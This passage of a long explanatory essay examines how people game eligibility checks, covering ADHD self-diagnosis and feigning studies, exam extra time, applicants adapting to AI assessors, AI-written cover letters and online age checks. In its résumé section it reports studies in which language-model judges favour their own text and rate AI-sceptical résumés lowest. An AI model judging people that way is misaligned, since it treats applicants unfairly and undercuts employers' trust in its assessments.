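Campaigns to reduce stigma also teach people the symptoms, and healthy people may recognise themselves in the list. Such lists are often wrong. Researchers at the University of British Columbia found that fewer than half the claims about symptoms in the 100 most-viewed TikTok videos about ADHD matched clinical guidelines, according to UBC Psychology's *ADHD misinformation on TikTok is shaping young adults' perceptions*.

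### An experiment with an awareness workshop

In *Inform and do no harm*, Sandra, Segal and colleagues (2025) tested whether accurate-looking awareness material has this effect too. They recruited young adults in Toronto who had no psychiatric diagnosis and scored below the high-risk range on an ADHD questionnaire. The 215 who completed the study believed they were evaluating health workshops for the university.

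The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of three workshops. The first was about ADHD and used material from popular advocacy organisations, including a video of a well-known advocate describing her own diagnosis. The second had the same content but opened with ten minutes on the *nocebo effect*, in which expecting to be ill leads people to notice ordinary problems and treat them as symptoms. The third, a control, was about dreams and sleep. All participants rated their agreement with the statement "I believe I have ADHD" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

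| Workshop | Rated it 3 or higher before | Just after | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADHD | 28% | 58% | 52% |
| ADHD with nocebo lesson | 26% | 41% | 35% |
| Sleep | 29% | 27% | 30% |

Half an hour of information about ADHD roughly doubled the share, and most of the increase remained a week later. By then, the group that had heard about the nocebo effect no longer differed detectably from the control group.

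The 58 per cent figure calls for caution because it counts ratings of 3, the midpoint of the scale, and so includes people who had merely become unsure. The ADHD workshop also ended with a writing exercise that asked participants whether their experiences might mean they had the disorder, which is a stronger prompt than most awareness posters give. Some of the new beliefs may have been correct, since the study admitted people who scored 14 to 17 on the questionnaire, and a score of 14 is usually taken as a sign of some risk. But if the workshop were mainly helping people with ADHD to recognise it, one would expect those with higher initial scores to be more likely to change their minds, and they were not.

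The participants had changed what they believed about themselves, but a week later they did not report more symptoms overall. A doctor who used only a symptom questionnaire would therefore have had no more reason to diagnose them than before. Sandra and colleagues did not measure whether anyone sought a diagnosis or asked for extra time, so the trial shows only an early step of what Hacking called a looping effect. Even so, the result makes it harder to assume that a student without ADHD who asks for an assessment must be lying.

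### Who can get the paperwork

Private schools seem to grant extra time at about the same rate as state schools once the difference in recorded special educational needs is taken into account. A larger share of their students get extra time, and people usually suspect that parents buy diagnoses. In Ofqual's figures, 24.1 per cent of private school pupils had special educational needs, compared with 16.5 per cent in state secondaries. As a rough check, dividing the share with extra time by the share with special needs gives 0.93 to 1.33 for private schools and 0.88 to 1.33 for state schools.

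Money may also affect who gets recorded as having a need. Some parents may choose a private school because their child is struggling, and others may pay for an assessment that a state school would not have arranged. Ofqual itself advises caution with the comparison, partly because the government's figure for private schools includes private special schools.

Money could also widen the gap between private and state schools without anyone buying a doubtful diagnosis, because a well-staffed school will find more of its genuine cases. Schools complain about the work and cost of identifying needs, collecting evidence and submitting applications, and they differ greatly in how many staff they have to do it. The gap may therefore exist largely because state-school pupils who should have extra time don't get it. If so, taking extra time away from private-school pupils would not help them. The totals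 are consistent with both this explanation and overdiagnosis in private schools, and quite possibly both occur.

### Students who say support is hard to get

Many disabled students can't get extra time just by asking for it. One respondent to the Disabled Students UK survey said that repeatedly having to convince others her difficulties were real was "exhausting, humiliating and, at times, traumatic". Only 52 per cent said they had all the support they needed. That was up from 38 per cent, but Dickinson warns that the improvement may partly reflect a change in the answer scale. The survey probably also misses many of the students with the least support. Universities had agreed adjustments for 87 per cent of respondents, whereas the national figure for students who declare a disability may be only about 30 per cent.

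Much of the trouble comes after the university's disability office has agreed to an adjustment, because other staff have to provide it and often nobody checks whether they do.

The system failed some of the Cambridge students Boyce interviewed by denying them help, whereas critics usually worry that it gives help too readily. One had screened positive for ADHD at the disability centre but got no adjustments because her processing skills were "high enough". Another took medication for anxiety but had no formal diagnosis, so the university turned her down. She then screened negative for ADHD and positive for slow processing, which the centre said it could not diagnose because she also had hearing problems. A third student, by contrast, found the university "almost too willing" to help.

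These accounts are compatible. A rule based on documents is easy for a student who already has them and hard for one who does not, and the difference between the two may have little to do with how disabled they are. One student spoke of a "big culture of having to advocate for yourself". Those who are good at this, or whose parents are, have an advantage whether or not they exaggerate. (A later section treats such unequal costs of qualifying as a formal result.)

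### Faking a questionnaire

Some people exaggerate their symptoms, and ADHD is a convenient condition for this. Everyone is sometimes forgetful or distracted, so someone faking it can draw on their own experience. Besides extra time, a diagnosis can bring stimulant medication or an excuse for past failures.

Assessors commonly begin with a rating scale. One widely used ADHD screener has six questions, such as how often the person has trouble "wrapping up the final details of a project". Each answer scores from 0 for "never" to 4 for "very often". Anyone can tell which answers point to ADHD. Someone who picks "often" every time scores 18 out of 24, which is enough for the high-risk range.

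*Malingering and Stimulant Medications Abuse, Misuse and Diversion* (Sadek, 2022) reviews experiments in which volunteers without ADHD tried to fake it, and reports that they could easily imitate the disorder on self-report scales. Coaching can add little, because the questions already describe the symptoms. *Malingering in ADHD behavioral rating scales* (Grandjean, Hochman and colleagues, 2025) compares five of the most common scales for adults and finds that only one, the Conners scale, has built-in checks for faking. These checks include items that sound like symptoms but that people with ADHD rarely report. Such items expose a faker who agrees with everything, but probably not one who only exaggerates real lapses.

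Many behaviours fall between honesty and faking. A student who describes his worst week and leaves out the good ones is presenting himself selectively, as most people would if they were afraid of not being believed. Questionnaires have no good way to correct for this.

### Faking a test of attention

Poor test performance is harder to fake convincingly. *Performance-validity tests* are designed to detect results that are implausibly bad even for someone with the condition. In *Feigning Adult ADHD on a Comprehensive Neuropsychological Test Battery* (Becke, Tucha and colleagues, 2023), students took a set of computer tests while pretending to have ADHD. Some received no information about the disorder. Others studied the diagnostic criteria, and a third group also learned how psychologists test for ADHD and try to catch fakers. The coached students had to pass a quiz on this material before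 they began.

The volunteers simulating ADHD exaggerated its effects on some tests. In a test of sustained attention, the median simulator missed 9 targets, compared with 2 for adults with ADHD and 1 for healthy students. In a test where participants had to respond to some shapes and ignore others, simulators responded wrongly 10 times, compared with 3 for the patients. They seem to have thought of ADHD as constantly missing things and pressing the wrong button. But on some of the more complicated tasks, such as switching between rules, fewer simulators than patients had very low scores.

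Becke and colleagues set the cutoff for each measure so that at least 90 per cent of the patients would pass. The best single measure then detected 64.9 per cent of the simulators, and the worst detected none. Counting suspicious results across all the measures worked about as well as the best single measure. Five or more suspicious results occurred in 58.9 per cent of simulators and in fewer than 10 per cent of patients, so about four in ten of those faking went undetected.

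The researchers combined the three coaching groups in this analysis, so 58.9 per cent is an average over novices and well-prepared fakers. They also tested the cutoffs on the same people they had used to set them, and such cutoffs usually do worse on new people. Real fakers have more at stake than students earning course credit, and may prepare better.

A test designed to detect faked ADHD does better. *The Development of an Embedded Figures Test* describes a visual task that looks demanding but that people with ADHD find about as easy as everyone else does, so making many errors on it is suspicious. The test caught 88 per cent of people simulating ADHD, some of whom had been coached, and wrongly flagged 10 per cent of patients.

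Whether these error rates are acceptable depends on how many applicants are faking. The table applies them to 1,000 people, assuming a false-alarm rate of 10 per cent for both tests.

| Test | Fakers among 1,000 | Fakers caught | Genuine patients flagged | Fakers among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer battery | 200 | 118 | 80 | 60% |
| Computer battery | 50 | 29 | 95 | 23% |
| Embedded figures | 200 | 176 | 80 | 69% |
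| Embedded figures | 50 | 44 | 95 | 32% |

If one in five applicants is faking, most of the people a test flags are fakers, though a large minority are not. If one in twenty is faking, even the better test flags about two genuine applicants for every faker. It would be hard to defend refusing someone extra time on a test result alone.

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Grandjean and colleagues cite estimates that between 5 and 50 per cent of students feign symptoms, a range too wide to be of much use. In *Cognitive Underperformance in a Mixed Neuropsychiatric Sample*, about 10 to 30 per cent of 464 people being evaluated for adult ADHD performed in a way that was not credible. But a failed validity test does not prove that someone is lying, because a poor reaction to a real illness can also cause implausibly bad performance. People who attend a specialist clinic may also differ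 from students who want extra time.

A more practical limitation is that many students will never take such a test. Doctors can diagnose ADHD without any cognitive tests, and English schools apply for extra time on the basis of a student's needs and way of working. If a teacher has watched a student fail to finish his work for two years, that is evidence he could not easily have faked in an afternoon. He might deliberately work slowly in class for months, but his marks would suffer, and few sixteen-year-olds plan that carefully.

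### Who gains from extra time

How much a student can gain by exaggerating a disability depends on how much extra time helps students who don't need it. If it helped only disabled students, a false diagnosis would give no advantage in an exam, and there would be little reason to check whether diagnoses are genuine. Researchers therefore study whether disabled students gain more from extra time than others do, and whether others gain at all.

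Most of the studies that Ofqual reviewed come from the United States and concern English and mathematics at university. Ofqual concludes that extra time generally helps students, and helps most when the standard time puts them under pressure. A disability that slows a student down increases that pressure, but many students without a disability feel it too, and extra time can help them as well. When everyone has enough time to attempt every question, extra time helps much less.

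Suppose three students take an exam with 60 equally hard questions. They know the material equally well, and each works at a steady pace. Ana has a disability and needs 90 minutes to finish, Ben needs 72 and Chloe needs 60.

| Time allowed | Ana answers | Ben answers | Chloe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| 75 minutes (25% extra) | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| 90 minutes | 60 | 60 | 60 |

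In the standard hour, Ana answers ten fewer questions than Ben only because she is slower. If she alone gets 25 per cent extra time, they answer the same number, which is the purpose of the adjustment. But Ben would also gain ten questions from the extra time, so he has a reason to want a diagnosis, while Chloe does not. If the exam lasts 90 minutes, none of them would benefit from extra time.

Real students don't work at a steady pace, and some use spare time to check their answers or mistakenly change right ones to wrong ones. The example also leaves out ability, since a student who doesn't know the answer gains little from another ten minutes. Still, it shows why it isn't enough to find that disabled students benefit from extra time, even a great deal, because everyone else can have a strong incentive to get it too.

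The incentive to seek extra time in GCSEs may be weaker than many parents suppose. Ofqual analysed six subjects and found only limited evidence of time pressure, with large differences between subjects and groups of students. But parents deciding whether to seek an assessment are unlikely to have read this research, and will act on how much they believe extra time helps.

### Giving everyone enough time

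In Colombia and in asylum cases, officials mostly tried to protect the category by checking people more carefully. Exam boards can do this too, and Ofqual has asked them to improve their monitoring. But exam boards can also give everyone plenty of time, which makes extra time nearly worthless to people who don't need it. Most of the earlier cases had no such option. A government cannot, for example, make poverty aid worthless to people who aren't poor.

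This would help people whom no disability test can help. The Cambridge student with attention problems and "high enough" processing skills would get her time without proving anything. So would a pupil at a school with nobody free to fill in the forms. Ben could still seek a diagnosis, but it would no longer get him more marks.

The policy also fits the purpose of these exams. Ofqual says GCSEs and A levels are not explicitly meant to test speed, and that an exam which puts students under undue time pressure partly measures how fast they work. It plans to set timing requirements for the next generation of qualifications so that the standard duration gives the vast majority of students enough time. This argument does not apply where speed is part of the skill, as it is for an interpreter, and the awarding body then has to decide how much speed the job requires.

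Extending the exam for everyone could harm students like Ana if the extension is too short and replaces their individual extra time. Suppose the exam board gives all three students 75 minutes and stops giving Ana any more. She answers 50 questions and Ben answers 60, so she is as far behind as she was when nobody had extra time. Either the standard time must be long enough for students like Ana, or she must keep her right to 25 per cent on top of it.

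Longer exams also cost more to run. Students in England took 18.2 million standard papers in summer 2025, and adding half an hour to each would create about nine million more student-hours to supervise. Schools would need exam rooms for longer, and some days could no longer fit two papers. Long sittings are also a burden for students with chronic pain or fatigue, and Ofqual notes that unlimited time could negatively affect some students.

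The alternative is to keep the hour and set fewer questions. With 40 questions instead of 60, Ana could finish in the standard time. This costs almost nothing to run, but a shorter paper covers less of the syllabus, and the mark depends more on luck with which questions come up. An exam board could make up for this with a second paper on another day, but it would then have to pay for the extra time.

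Even with ample time, some students would still need individual adjustments. Between 4.8 and 7.7 per cent of English exam students have approval for a human or computer reader, and others need someone to write for them or a paper in Braille. A small number have approval for more than 25 per cent extra time. All these students would still have to show what they need. But a Braille paper is of no use to sighted students, so there is little reason to worry about them pretending to need one.

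## Job applicants who believe that an AI is judging them

Job applicants who learn that an AI will assess them usually have to guess which traits will count in their favor, whereas a student filling in an ADHD questionnaire can tell which answers count. Many people guess that AI assessments favor logic over feelings and intuition, and they describe themselves accordingly.

Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, call this the "AI assessment effect" and tested it in 12 studies with 13,342 participants. They also surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based assessment for real jobs. Those who more strongly suspected that an algorithm was judging them reported adjusting their behaviour more. But the correlation was only 0.12, so suspicion accounted for less than 2 per cent of the variation in reported adjustment, and a survey cannot show that the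 suspicion caused the adjustment.

### Analytical answers for an AI

For their pilot study, Goergen and colleagues posted two advertisements for the same event planner job on the freelancing platform Upwork. One said that an AI would assess applications, and the other said that a person would. Applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and those who expected an AI rated themselves as slightly more analytical.

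These were real applicants, but the researchers could not assign them properly at random. They invited freelancers in alternating batches to one advertisement or the other, and only 354 of the 1,861 invited applied. Analytical people may simply have been more willing to apply to an AI. The form also asked applicants to describe themselves "to convince" the assessor, which more or less encouraged them to perform.

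The later studies recruited people online and did assign them at random. The table gives average self-descriptions on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers mean more analytical.

| Study | Participants | Human assessor | AI assessor | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upwork pilot | 278 | 4.02 | 4.41 | 0.25 |
| Imagined college application | 513 | 5.59 | 6.00 | 0.44 |
| Imagined job application, representative US sample | 1,166 | 5.00 | 5.46 | 0.30 |
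| Study with a no-assessment group | 1,138 | 5.60 | 5.85 | 0.26 |

The effect size is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium, so most of these effects are small. With an effect of 0.25, a randomly chosen person facing an AI would give a more analytical answer than a randomly chosen person facing a human about 57 times in 100. If the assessor made no difference, this would happen 50 times in 100.

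Whether the assessor was an AI or a human affected people's beliefs much more than their behaviour. Participants in the college study expected the AI to favour analytical qualities more than the human would, with average ratings of 5.79 and 4.19, an effect size of 1.23. Most people apparently hold this belief quite firmly but adjust their answers only a little.

In the fourth study in the table, a third group described how they approached tasks without any mention of assessment. Their average was 5.42, compared with 5.60 for people facing a human and 5.85 for people facing an AI. So people made themselves sound more analytical for either assessor, but the increase was more than twice as large for an AI. Goergen and colleagues treat the 5.42 as an approximation of the truth. It may be closer to the truth than the other averages, but it is still based on what people said about themselves rather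 than on observation of their work.

People who believed an AI was judging them also described themselves as less creative, less willing to take risks, less concerned with ethical and social considerations, and less inclined to make an effort. Since few employers want people who make less effort, this suggests that participants were adapting to their idea of what AI is like, not just saying whatever would make them look good.

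### What the 27 per cent means

The same study imagined an employer who accepts everyone whose analytical score is above 6 out of 7. Under that rule, 27 per cent of participants would get the job only if an AI assessed them and not if a human did. This group would include someone who scores 5.8 when assessed by a human and 6.2 when assessed by an AI. The researchers chose 6 as an example, and other thresholds produced similar patterns.

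No real employer made these decisions, and the figure does not show that AI will change the outcome for a quarter of applicants. People rarely give identical answers to two surveys several days apart, so some would cross the threshold even if the assessor stayed the same. Most employers also have a fixed number of vacancies. If ten people apply for one job and each sounds a quarter of a point more analytical, the same person still comes first. The result changes only if some applicants adjust more than others. In the representative sample, the effect was stronger among younger people, but it did not clearly depend on the other characteristics Goergen and colleagues tested, such as personality and familiarity with AI.

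### A ranking with something at stake

Imagined applications had no real consequences for participants, so the later experiments used a task that did. Participants ranked eight traits, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. They knew the ranking would determine whether they could join an exclusive pool of research participants.

The researchers added up the positions of the four analytical traits. Someone who ranked all four first would score 10 and someone who ranked them last would score 26, so a lower score means a more analytical self-description. These are the median scores:

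| Experiment | Human assessor | AI assessor | Third group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic ranking task | 18 | 16 | – |
| Third group considers that its beliefs about AI may be wrong | 20 | 18 | 20 |
| Third group explains why AI might value intuition | 20 | 19 | 21 |
| Third group hears that AI assesses first and a human decides | 20 | 18 | 19 |

A two-point difference is like moving one analytical trait above two intuitive ones. In the basic task, a person facing an AI gave the more analytical ranking about 56 times in 100, so the effect is real but again small.

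The second and third experiments tested whether beliefs about AI caused the change. In the second, participants wrote down reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, and the effect disappeared. In the third, participants explained why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, and then described themselves as slightly more intuitive than people assessed by a human did. This is good evidence that applicants respond to what they think the AI rewards. But many people dropped out when they reached the writing task. In the second experiment, 196 people left the group that had to write, compared with fewer than 30 in each of the other groups, and those who stayed may have been unusually conscientious.

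The last experiment copied a common practice among employers, telling applicants that AI would handle the early stages but a human would make the final decision. Applicants' rankings fell between those for a human alone and those for an AI alone. Employers who leave the final decision to a human so that applicants behave normally will therefore probably remove only part of the effect.

### When the guess is wrong

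Applicants who make themselves sound analytical may be wrong about what the AI is scoring. One commercial interview platform scores videos for "affinity", which its makers define by traits such as politeness, compassion and cooperation. The software estimates these traits from facial expressions. It is doubtful that a face reveals them, but an applicant who hid her warmth to impress this software would probably lower her score.

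Software can also reward things few applicants would think of, such as their attitude to AI. *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) compared versions of the same résumé that expressed different attitudes to AI. Most of the language models tested (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) rated the sceptical version lowest. Its sceptical text was professional and constructive, and stressed checking AI's work and keeping humans responsible for it, which many employers would consider a strength.

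Expecting to be judged by an AI can also change the work people do. *When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) reports an online experiment with a real task, in which people produced more when they knew that an AI would evaluate them, but the quality was lower for a given quantity. They were also more likely to use outside tools, including language models, although this did not seem to explain the other differences. The participants may have thought that an AI would give higher scores for volume or fail to detect careless work.

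Applicants may even come to fit a mistaken assessment. In *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, Bauer and Gill (2023) showed people algorithmic scores that were fundamentally wrong, and their behaviour shifted towards the scores. They helped make a false description true, like the depositors in Merton's parable, who ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money after hearing a rumour that it is insolvent.

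### Faking in recorded interviews

An applicant who stresses her analytical side may be telling the truth. Other applicants make false claims, and they did so long before employers used AI. Survey evidence cited in *Better Together* (2025) suggests that most applicants admit to claiming sought-after skills they lack.

It is not clear whether AI makes applicants more deceptive. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) studied 144 pairs of interviewees and interviewers. Applicants invented less when AI helped with the assessment, and deceived less in recorded interviews than in live ones. *Revealing the influence of AI and its interfaces* (Suen and Hung, 2024), an earlier field study with real applicants, compared several versions of an AI interview. Some versions increased honest or deceptive self-promotion and others reduced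 it.

In *From Opacity to Transparency*, Lakhiwal, Liu and colleagues found more deception when an AI was the expected evaluator. Suen also worked on this study, so a difference between research teams is not an obvious explanation. In the main experiment, 466 people recorded answers to interview questions for a managerial job, then rated their agreement with statements such as "I told fictional stories to best present my credentials". People who had been told only that an AI would evaluate them reported making up more than people who expected a human evaluator. They also reported more stress and less use of honest self-promotion.

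The researchers repeated this with a real job. They paid participants $3 to write a short text and then invited them to record an interview for a second job, which paid $50 for two hours' work and had 100 openings. On a scale from 1 to 7, the 103 people facing an unexplained AI reported inventing more than those facing a human, by 0.42 points. The average across all 398 participants was 1.51, so most said they had invented little or nothing.

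People who lie in an interview may also lie about it afterwards, so the researchers asked outside evaluators to read each applicant's text and then watch the interview. The evaluators noticed more embellishment in the group facing an unexplained AI, which makes it less likely that this group was just more willing to admit to lying.

The software did not detect applicants' embellishments. In the main experiment, applicants facing an unexplained AI received an average affinity score of 61 out of 100, compared with 57 for those expecting a human. Human evaluators in the second experiment rated the same kind of applicant about 0.4 standard deviations lower. Embellishing for the AI may therefore have raised applicants' software scores but lowered their ratings from people.

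The results may conflict with Suen and Hung's partly because applicants knew different things about the AI. An AI that helps a human interviewer also differs from one that seems to make the judgement alone. Chance may also have contributed, since the 2025 study divided its 144 pairs among four conditions.

### Why an easy letter says little

In these interviews, applicants still had to speak for themselves. An applicant can now have a language model write her cover letter, which changes what an employer can learn from it.

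A good letter can be evidence of ability even if the job involves no writing. As the economist Michael Spence explained in 1973, a signal separates strong applicants from weak ones if it is harder for the weak ones to produce, so that only the strong find it worthwhile.

Suppose Nina and Paul bid for the same programming job. Nina's work would be worth $200 to the employer, and she asks for $120. Paul's work would be worth $140, and he asks for $90. Nina understands the job at once and could write a tailored letter in 10 minutes, but Paul would need an hour. Both value their time at $30 an hour, and a tailored letter would raise either one's expected earnings by $15.

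Writing a tailored letter costs Nina $5 and Paul $30, so only Nina writes one. The employer knows from experience that tailored letters come from stronger programmers, so it hires her. With a language model, either of them can write one in a minute for 50 cents, so both send one.

| | Nina | Paul |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of a tailored letter without AI | $5 | $30 |
| Employer's expected gain when only Nina sends one | $200 − $120 = $80 | $140 − $90 = $50 |
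| Cost of a tailored letter with AI | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| Employer's expected gain when both send one | $170 − $120 = $50 | $170 − $90 = $80 |

Once the letters look alike, the employer's best estimate of the value of either applicant's work is the average, $170. Paul is cheaper, so he gets the job, and the employer gains $50 instead of $80. (This assumes that the employer infers nothing from Nina's higher price.) Nina cannot solve the problem by writing her own letter, because it would look much like the one Paul's software wrote.

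### Cover letters after ChatGPT

Employers use Freelancer.com to hire people for short online jobs. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs on the platform between January 2021 and July 2024. ChatGPT came out midway through this period, and in April 2023 the platform introduced its own tool for writing applications with one click. Employers could not see who had used the tool.

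A language model scored each application from 0 to 18 for how well it fitted the job. The model answered nine questions, such as whether the applicant had clearly read the job description. Tailoring to the job counted twice as much as general qualities such as good English. Text copied almost word for word from an earlier application earned no points for tailoring. The researchers also measured how long applicants took to apply after opening the job page.

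Before ChatGPT, applicants who spent longer on their letters usually wrote more tailored ones, though the average time was only about a minute and a half. Among people who got the job, those with better letters were more likely to finish it with a five-star rating. Employers seem to have known this, since an applicant whose letter scored one standard deviation higher had the same advantage as one who bid $25.67 less.

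By the spring of 2024 that advantage had fallen to $14.85, and the letter no longer predicted whether a worker would do the job well. Letters written with the platform's tool scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for all letters before ChatGPT. Scores also varied more than before, so employers could still tell the letters apart, but they learned less about the applicants from the differences.

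Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, examined 5 million letters from the same platform using a simpler measure, based on the words a letter shared with the job description. The platform offered its tool only to people with certain paid memberships, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else before and after its launch. Using the tool raised an applicant's chance of a reply by an estimated 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%, though the result was not statistically significant by the usual standard. The advantage faded after about two months. The tool helped weak writers most, as one would expect if it replaced a skill good writers already had.

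The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply fell by 51 per cent, and the correlation with getting an offer fell by 79 per cent. Both papers use data from Freelancer.com, so they are not fully independent.

*Labor market signals* (2026) draws on two field experiments with cover letters. Language models improved the letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interviews, because the improvements were mostly in standard passages that mattered little to recruiters. Recruiters who learned that applicants were using AI placed more value on good letters written by people.

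Galdin and Silbert also estimated who would lose if letters became useless. Using data from before ChatGPT, they simulated a market in which employers learned only the price and facts such as the applicant's reputation and country from applications. Employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often. More able workers tended to need higher pay, so they did badly once employers chose mainly on price, as Nina did. Employers gained less than 1 per cent overall, because lower wages more than made up for worse work.

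These percentages come from a simulation, not from actual hires. Real letters kept some of their value, and real employers turned to other evidence. The advantage of a good reputation, measured the same way as the advantage of a good letter, rose from $28 to $46. Cui and colleagues likewise found that employers relied more on past reviews, and found no change in the overall hiring rate.

### Language models that judge résumés

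Many employers also use language models to read applications. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested whether these models favour text they wrote themselves. The researchers took 2,245 real résumés written before language models were common, removed the opening summary from each, and had several models write a new one from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the original and chose the one it judged stronger.

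The five larger models with the strongest bias favoured their own text by 67 to 82 percentage points, after the researchers adjusted for length, style and similarity to the rest of the résumé. A gap of 82 points means the model would choose its own summary 91 times in 100 and the human one 9. These adjustments cannot account for everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also asked people to compare some of the pairs. The three models tested this way tended to choose their own version even when people thought the human-written one was better.

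Language models often seem to favour text written by language models, and some models' text more than others'. The evidence that an applicant should use the same model as the employer is much weaker. When models compared their own summaries with those of other models, the results were mixed, and GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) also finds a preference for text from particular models, regardless of the candidate's quality.

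Xu and colleagues also simulated shortlisting for 24 occupations. In each round, a model chose four résumés from ten, half with human summaries and half with its own. Résumés with the model's summaries were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting. But each pool contained two versions of the same five people's résumés, so the two groups differed only in their summaries. In a real pool, differences in experience would probably matter more and wording less. The models date from 2023 and 2024, so the exact figures may not apply to newer ones.

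To reduce the model's bias, the researchers either told it to ignore whether a human or an AI had written the text or had it vote with two much smaller models that showed little bias.

| Model | Original bias | After the instruction | After the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82 | 61 | 30 |
| LLaMA 3.3 | 79 | 30 | 23 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72 | 60 | 29 |

The vote reduced bias, but a small model can be unbiased because it judges badly. Replacing the two small models with coin tosses would have halved GPT-4o's bias, from 82 to 41. The real vote reduced bias somewhat more than that, but employers would also need to know whether it picked better candidates.

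### What employers can do

Employers could tell applicants what the AI assesses. Illinois and New York City require employers to disclose some uses of AI in hiring, but Goergen and colleagues' experiments suggest that merely knowing an AI is involved is enough to change how people describe themselves.

According to the University of Georgia's *Interviewing with AI?*, Lakhiwal and colleagues also told one group of applicants that the AI would look at their facial expressions, the sentiment of their words and specific keywords, and would rate qualities such as teamwork and work style. The fabrication and stress these applicants reported fell to about the level of people facing a human, both in the main experiment and with the $50 job. A similar explanation made no difference to people facing a human, probably because they already had a fair idea of what to expect.

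People who know the criteria can game them, as officials did in Colombia, but these applicants learned only what the system looked at, not how many points a smile was worth. An exact formula, like the one used in a Kenyan experiment (described later), might have a different effect. Disclosure also did not improve the software. Human evaluators who could see the AI scores relied on them and discounted their own judgement, although the scores did not distinguish honest applicants from dishonest ones.

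Employers who add an AI-evaluated interview to find the best people may lose many of them before it begins. *Better Together* describes a 2026 trial with roughly 3,000 applicants for technical jobs in the United States. Requiring a recorded interview that an AI would evaluate reduced the number who continued by about 53 per cent, and the best-qualified applicants and women were especially likely to leave. *The Unintended Effects of Recruitment Technology*, which appears to cover the same trial, reports that recorded audio or video stages deterred 44 to 53 per cent of applicants.

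AI interviews can work well when humans judge the answers. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026) summarises a large trial by Jabarian and Henkel, who randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI interviewer or a choice between them. Among the 53,660 applications in the first two groups, AI interviews led to more job offers, more people starting work and more of them staying, at least in the short term. The AI only asked the questions, and human recruiters evaluated the interviews and made the decisions, so applicants had less reason to perform for the AI.

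Live conversations and tests make it harder for an applicant to rely on a language model. In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin recommends them for more valuable jobs. A work sample completed at home has the same weakness as a cover letter, since a model may have produced it. Employers who want to see an applicant's own ability would have to watch her work. If they are happy for her to use AI on the job, they could let her use it in the test too and judge the result.

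Past work is harder to fake than a letter, but relying on reviews favours people who already have them. On Freelancer.com, the share of applications from people who had never won a job there rose from 13 to 21 per cent after ChatGPT's release, as employers began to give reputation more weight. Galdin also suggests hiring someone for the first tenth of a job before offering the rest. This costs more than reading a letter, but it would let someone with no reviews show what she can do.

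## Looking adult to an online age check

Whether someone is 18 is a matter of fact, whereas an employer and a job applicant can honestly disagree about how analytical the applicant is. Most people also own a document that proves their age. It is still hard for websites to tell adults from children, because they usually cannot see visitors, and many visitors would rather not show the document. A minor can become an adult only by getting older. A child who wants access sooner has to lie about their age, change something the check treats as a sign of age, or hope the check makes a mistake.

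### Where access depends on age

Australia's law setting a minimum age of 16 for social media accounts, the first of its kind in the world, took effect on 10 December 2025. Platforms must take "reasonable steps" to stop younger children from having accounts. The regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, thinks the law covers ten platforms, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube. Children and parents face no penalty. A 12-year-old may still watch videos without logging in.

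A court can fine a platform up to 49.5 million Australian dollars. To win a case, the regulator must show that the platform lacked appropriate systems, not just that some children still have accounts (eSafety, *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues*). In June 2026 the government proposed doubling the maximum fine and letting the regulator demand board minutes and internal emails (Stanciuc, 2026, *Australia moves to double Big Tech fines and arm its regulator*). A Senate committee supported stronger powers and higher penalties in August (So, 2026, *Senate committee backs bill boosting eSafety commissioner authority*). By October the government was planning to sue Meta, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Hutchinson (2026), *Australia prepares to sue social platforms over age violations*.

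Britain first imposed age checks on sites that carry pornography. Since July 2025, the Online Safety Act 2023 has required these sites to use "highly effective" checks to keep out under-18s. *Childhood first* (2026), from the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, announced in December that the minimum age for social media accounts would rise to 16 on 26 May 2027. The government expects the rule to cover most of the platforms on the Australian list, plus Discord and Pinterest, but not messaging apps or services such as Duolingo and Spotify. Ofcom, the British regulator, will publish the final list in May.

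Chatbot companies have also begun to separate adults from minors. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that it would estimate whether people were under 18 from the way they used ChatGPT, and would give them the version for teenagers if it was unsure. An adult mistaken for a teenager would still get this restricted version rather than no service, and would be able to prove their age. Two months later Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them. Both companies had faced lawsuits from parents of teenagers who had died by suicide.

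### What each check reads

The easiest way to claim an age online is to type a date of birth into a form. Anyone can type any date, so neither regulator accepts this as sufficient evidence. Platforms that want better evidence can check documents, estimate age from a face or infer it from behaviour.

A document check reads a passport or driving licence, often together with a live picture of the person holding it. Some companies instead ask a bank what date of birth it has on record. A genuine document rarely has the wrong date of birth, so the main risk is that someone other than its owner is presenting it. Adults who have no suitable document or bank account fail these checks.

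Facial age estimation software guesses a person's age from a selfie, without needing to identify them. Mistakes are most common near the age limit, since a 15-year-old looks much like a 16-year-old. An Australian government trial found the method effective for people considerably older or younger than the limit, according to eSafety's March 2026 compliance update, *Social Media Minimum Age*.

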